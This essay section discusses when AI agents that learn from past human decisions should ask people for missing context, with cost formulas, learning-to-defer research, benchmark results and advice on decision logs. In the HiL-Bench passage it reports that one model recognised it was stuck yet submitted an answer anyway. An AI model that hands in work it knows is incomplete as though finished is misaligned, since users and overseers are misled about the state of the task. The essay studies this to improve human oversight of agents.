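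## When should the agent ask a human, and whom?

An agent that lacks the authority to decide a case can still prepare it for a human to decide. Even with that authority, an agent may do better to ask first. Whom it should ask depends on why past decisions differed.

In the phone-call shop, the agent needs to know whether one customer called. It can search the shop's phone records or ask him. The manager is a poor person to ask, because they know the policy but probably not who phoned. In the shop with fixed habits, the clerks have all the facts but disagree about how generous to be. Only someone with authority over the returns policy can settle that, since a clerk would just describe a personal habit.

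If the clerks decide at random and grant 60% of requests, asking one of them adds a delay and leaves the answer just as random. Asking three and following the majority barely helps, because the majority would grant about 65% of requests and two such panels would still disagree on 46% of them. Several independent opinions work better when most people lean clearly towards one answer, or when the answer is a number, since averaging four independent estimates halves the noise. For late returns, the manager could write a rule instead.

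In *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, Jain, Khurana and colleagues (2026) also match the response to the type of problem. In their example, a physics teacher plans to move a student on to harder material once the student gets 80% of routine exercises right. The student gets 85% but can't explain the idea behind them. The 80% threshold doesn't measure what the teacher cares about, so an assistant should point this out before it sets more exercises. The researchers suggest that people reconsider their goals when the goals are in dispute, investigate when the dispute is about cause and effect, and negotiate when it is about procedures or roles. The paper reports no experiments, and its scheme doesn't cover noise.

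An agent that doesn't know why past decisions differ should start with the easiest check that could reveal the cause. After searching the files, it might ask an experienced clerk, "What would you need to know to decide this?" The answer "Whether he phoned" suggests hidden context, while "It depends who's on the desk" suggests that individual clerks have fixed habits. The agent should still verify the answer, because people often don't know what influences them.

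### What a question is worth

Asking is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm to justify the time it takes. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.5 chance that hidden context explains why past decisions differ. If it does, the most common past action is wrong with probability 0.4, and a wrong action does 50 units of harm. If it doesn't, either action is fine. Taking the most common action without asking then does 0.5 × 0.4 × 50 = 10 units of harm on average.

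If a question costs 4 and always brings out the missing fact, the agent should ask, because it spends 4 to avoid an expected loss of 10. But if the person it asks has the fact only 30% of the time, the question saves 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is less than it costs. In general, asking pays when

$$h \times w \times L \times k > c$$

where $h$ is the chance of hidden context, $w$ the chance that the usual action is then wrong, $L$ the loss, $k$ the chance that the person has the missing fact, and $c$ the cost of asking.

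The agent can't get $h$ from the log, but a rough guess is often enough. If the person is fully informed and the other numbers are unchanged, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of hidden context is above 20%. The formula also assumes that people who lack the fact say so, and a clerk who guesses confidently instead could make the decision worse.

The result changes when the harm is irreversible. Suppose the agent is about to delete a customer's account, and a wrong deletion means a loss of 1,000 because nobody can restore the data. The expected loss from acting now is 200. Asking even the person who has the fact 30% of the time reduces that loss by 60 and adds only 4. If that person replies, "Nothing that I know of", hidden context becomes only a little less likely, and the expected loss from acting is still about 165. The agent should then ask someone else or wait. It could also suspend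 the account instead of deleting it, which would make a mistake easy to correct and a question less necessary.

Asking a question is useless if no answer would change what the agent does. Jain, Khurana and colleagues therefore want assistants to ask only about points that could change what they recommend. If the shop refunds anything under $5 whatever the reason for the return, its agent has no reason to ask why a customer returned a pair of laces late.

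How much of a person's time the agent should take up with a question also depends on how many cases the answer will settle. A customer's answer about a phone call settles one request, while a manager's answer about how to treat late returns can settle the next thousand, so the agent can justify taking much more of the manager's time.

The manager also has to decide how much to leave to the agent. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, prove that someone willing to delegate every decision to an agent must see its values as almost perfectly aligned with their own. Delegating only one type of decision requires much less alignment. Many people use a financial adviser who charges more than they would like, because the adviser knows more than they do. Similarly, the shop could reasonably trust an agent with late returns but not with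 closing accounts.

### Learning when to hand over

Developers can also train a system to decide which cases to leave to people, which is called *learning to defer*. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) describes the standard version, in which the system either chooses an action or hands the case to a human whose way of deciding never changes.

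The system compares its own expected mistakes with the human's. Suppose it gets 10% of ordinary returns wrong and 40% of returns involving damaged parcels, while clerks get 15% and 20% wrong. It should handle the ordinary returns itself and pass the damaged parcels to the clerks, provided that the improvement is worth their time. If the clerks also got 40% of the damaged parcels wrong, passing them on would gain nothing, so being unsure isn't a sufficient reason to defer.

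Hidden context makes it hard to estimate how well the system would do alone. Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, give the example of customer service staff who choose a compensation plan partly by how upset the caller sounds, which their computer system never recorded. They work through the problem with a small numerical example, which we can apply to two such plans. (They count losses, and the figures here are the same amounts as gains.)

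Half of the customers gain 2 from plan A and nothing from plan B. The other half gain 1 from plan B and nothing from plan A. The two groups look alike in the records, but staff can partly tell them apart and choose the right plan 80% of the time. The average gain per customer is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, compared with 1.0 if everyone got plan A.

The records make plan A look better than it is. Of the customers who received it, 80% belonged to the group it helps, so recipients gained 1.6 on average. A system that applies that average to all customers will rate plan A above the staff's 1.2, stop deferring to them, and give everyone plan A. The average gain will then be 1.0.

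To prevent this, Gao and Yin set a limit on how strongly unrecorded information could have swayed the staff's choices. Their method then assumes the worst case for the system within that limit. In the example, the worst case for plan A is 1.0, so the system leaves these customers to the staff.

How well the method works depends on the limit. In a simulation with artificial data, the method brought no improvement when the limit was far too low. In simulations of lending and stroke treatment, it was less effective when the limit was too high, but still useful.

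*B-Learner* (2023) tests a simpler rule, in which the system recommends a treatment only if the range of its possible effects excludes zero. For example, the system recommends a drug if its benefit could be anywhere from 2 to 9 points, but leaves the decision to an expert if the benefit could be anywhere from −1 to 6. The rule doesn't depend on whether the expert is likely to do any better.

It matters which person the agent asks. Only about 10% of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, so handing a case to whichever judge is free could easily make the decision worse. Gao and Yin extend their method to choose a particular person for each case. They simulated three loan officers, two of whom rarely looked for information beyond the application. Sending cases to specific officers worked significantly better than the alternatives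 when the assumed limits were correct. But a real organisation would have to find out who has the useful information, and that person could soon have too much to do.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the number of cases that need a human. Their system learns from past experts' decisions where the experts seem to have been consistent, and from outcomes where they don't, so it would not copy a split in past decisions. In child protection, though, the recorded outcome was whether a child was later removed from home, which doesn't count children who were at risk but needed other help.

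### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Learning to defer requires knowing which results are good. Imitation learning doesn't use results, so an imitator needs another way to decide when to ask. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator that asks when its plausible models of the person it copies predict different actions.

The imitator starts with many models, each of which assigns a probability to every action in every situation. It gives more weight to models that predict the person's choices well, and uses only those with the most weight. It sets its probability of taking each action to the lowest that any of those models assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person to decide.

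Suppose two models of the shop's clerks are still plausible. One predicts 90% grants and 10% refusals, and the other predicts 30% and 70%. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that either model gives it, so it grants with probability 30%, refuses with probability 10% and asks a human with the remaining 60%. After more observations, the plausible models might predict 62% and 58% grants. The imitator would then grant with probability 58%, refuse with probability 38% and ask with probability 4%.

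Eventually every plausible model may predict 60% grants and 40% refusals. The lowest figures for each outcome then add up to 100%, so the imitator stops asking. It has learned how often clerks grant late returns but not why, so even if the phone calls explain the split, it will still grant and refuse at random.

For some tasks, it is enough to know how often the human makes each choice. Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each recommendation, the travel agent decides whether the restaurant should have features such as a Michelin star or plenty of vegetarian dishes. The clients want variety, so the travel agent chooses these features partly at random, and a client quits if the mix becomes clearly wrong. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the travel agent. Over 32,768 time steps,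 which would include roughly 12,300 requests for a restaurant, it asked for help an average of about 487 times, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the human in charge, it remains unlikely with the imitator. The proof assumes that the human's true way of deciding is among the imitator's models, which they admit is often unrealistic, and that an action has the same effect whoever chose it. The phone-call shop doesn't meet the second condition, because a clerk's refunds always go to customers who phoned, while many of the imitator's go to customers who didn't.

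An agent that learns from past decisions should ask a human when it can't predict what people would do. It should also ask when it can predict how often people will grant or refuse apparently identical requests but can't explain why their decisions differ, provided the stakes justify taking up someone's time. In that second situation, it should ask what the decision depends on, because the answer might reveal context missing from the log, such as phone calls. Asking only whether the person would grant this request would add another decision to the log without explaining the difference.

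### Do current agents ask?

An agent can only ask for missing information if it notices that something is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents notice this on 300 programming and database tasks. They removed three to five necessary details from each task or made them vague. One task, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". The agents could ask a simulated human, which answered only questions about the missing or vague details.

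The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the details and then when it had to ask for them. It also shows the share of gaps that each model asked about.

| Model | Database: all details | Database: had to ask | Gaps found | Software: all details | Software: had to ask | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
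| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The scores fell this far partly because an agent had to fill every gap to solve a task. If it had an 80% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four only 41% of the time. But even the best model found barely 60% of the gaps.

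The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models usually went ahead on a wrong assumption without noticing the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 was better at noticing gaps, but in 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, it recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. On the database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked broad questions, only 36% of which concerned a real gap.

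Many gaps became visible only once the work had started. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the databases, but 11% when it could only read the tasks. An agent that asks all its questions at the beginning will miss many gaps.

Newer models have since replaced all four. Training also seems to help. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised irrelevant ones, it got better at asking and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks. Every task in the benchmark had something missing, so the results don't show how often these agents would interrupt someone about a task with nothing missing.

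In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs worth at least $4,000 each. Each agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client, and then wrote the software without further help.

Asking the client made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks when it couldn't talk to the client, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71% under the same three conditions. The best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% after questioning the client. The models also misunderstood some of what the client told them, and later gave wrong answers about 3 to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained, depending on the model.

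Li and colleagues told the agents to ask, so these results show how well agents ask when told to, not whether they would ask unprompted. Recognizing the need to ask may be even harder with split records, because a vague request for software gives some warning that details are missing, while the shop's log has every field filled in.

### Too many questions

If a human had to approve everything, the agent wouldn't need to notice gaps, but the approvals would take up much of the time it was supposed to save. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to explain why human approval often provides little protection. Reviewers need to know what the agent can do, see what it has done, and have the power and time to intervene. Otherwise, approval only looks like supervision, and the reviewer may get the blame for a failure they couldn't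 have prevented. A more reliable agent can be harder to supervise, because people stop expecting mistakes.

Extra questions can also make the useful ones less valuable. In the calculation above, a manager who spots the missing fact 80% of the time saves 8 per question, at a cost of 4. If the agent starts sending every return for approval, the hurried manager might spot the fact only 35% of the time. Each question about a late return would then save 3.5, which is less than its cost, even though the manager has the same information available.

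Passi and Singh recommend giving people practical ways to set an agent's limits before it starts. For example, the manager could require approval only for late returns above $200. The agent would then interrupt the manager less often, and the manager would be more likely to give the remaining questions proper attention.

Developers' guidelines leave much of this open. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's aims and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, says that an agent with incomplete instructions is expected to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

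These passages are compatible if the agent fills in harmless details and asks about consequential ones. But "as appropriate" is a standard in Hart's sense, and two agents could apply it differently to the same late return. The shop also has to supply facts that a general guideline can't include, such as that the courier's delays are in the phone records and that only the manager can approve an exception.

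### What to write down

If nobody records a human's answer, the next agent will have to ask again. Jain, Khurana and colleagues propose a log that people could use to see why a decision was made. It would list the assumptions behind each decision, the evidence for them, and whether the people responsible had accepted, rejected or disputed them. The system would block an important action that rested on an unsettled assumption unless an expert explicitly overrode the block and the log recorded the risk.

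A shop needs something simpler, but it should at least record what kind of answer the agent received, because that determines which other cases the answer applies to.

| Answer | Kind | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| "He phoned on Monday about the courier" | Fact | This request |
| "Accept returns up to a week late" | Ruling by the manager | Every request until the manager changes it |
| "I'd refuse, but it's a close call" | One clerk's opinion | This request, and only as advice |

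Without the middle column, an agent might turn one clerk's opinion into a rule for everyone. The fact about the phone call could also be a reason to add a log field where staff record courier delays. Keeping the words "close call" also helps a later analyst distinguish a choice between two acceptable answers from a firm disagreement.

The agent should also record what it looked for and didn't find. For example, it should write "No phone record found" rather than leave the field empty, which could mean that nobody checked. The shop could measure noise by occasionally sending a finished case to a second person with the first decision hidden. Even 50 such cases a year would give a rough inconsistency rate and cost far less than a full noise audit.

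The log must also show whether a human or an agent made each decision. Suppose the shop's clerks granted 60 of the original 100 requests and refused 40, and the agent reads those requests and grants the next 900. The log now contains 960 grants and 40 refusals. An analyst who can't tell the agent's decisions from the clerks' will see a settled practice of granting late returns, even though the clerks were divided.
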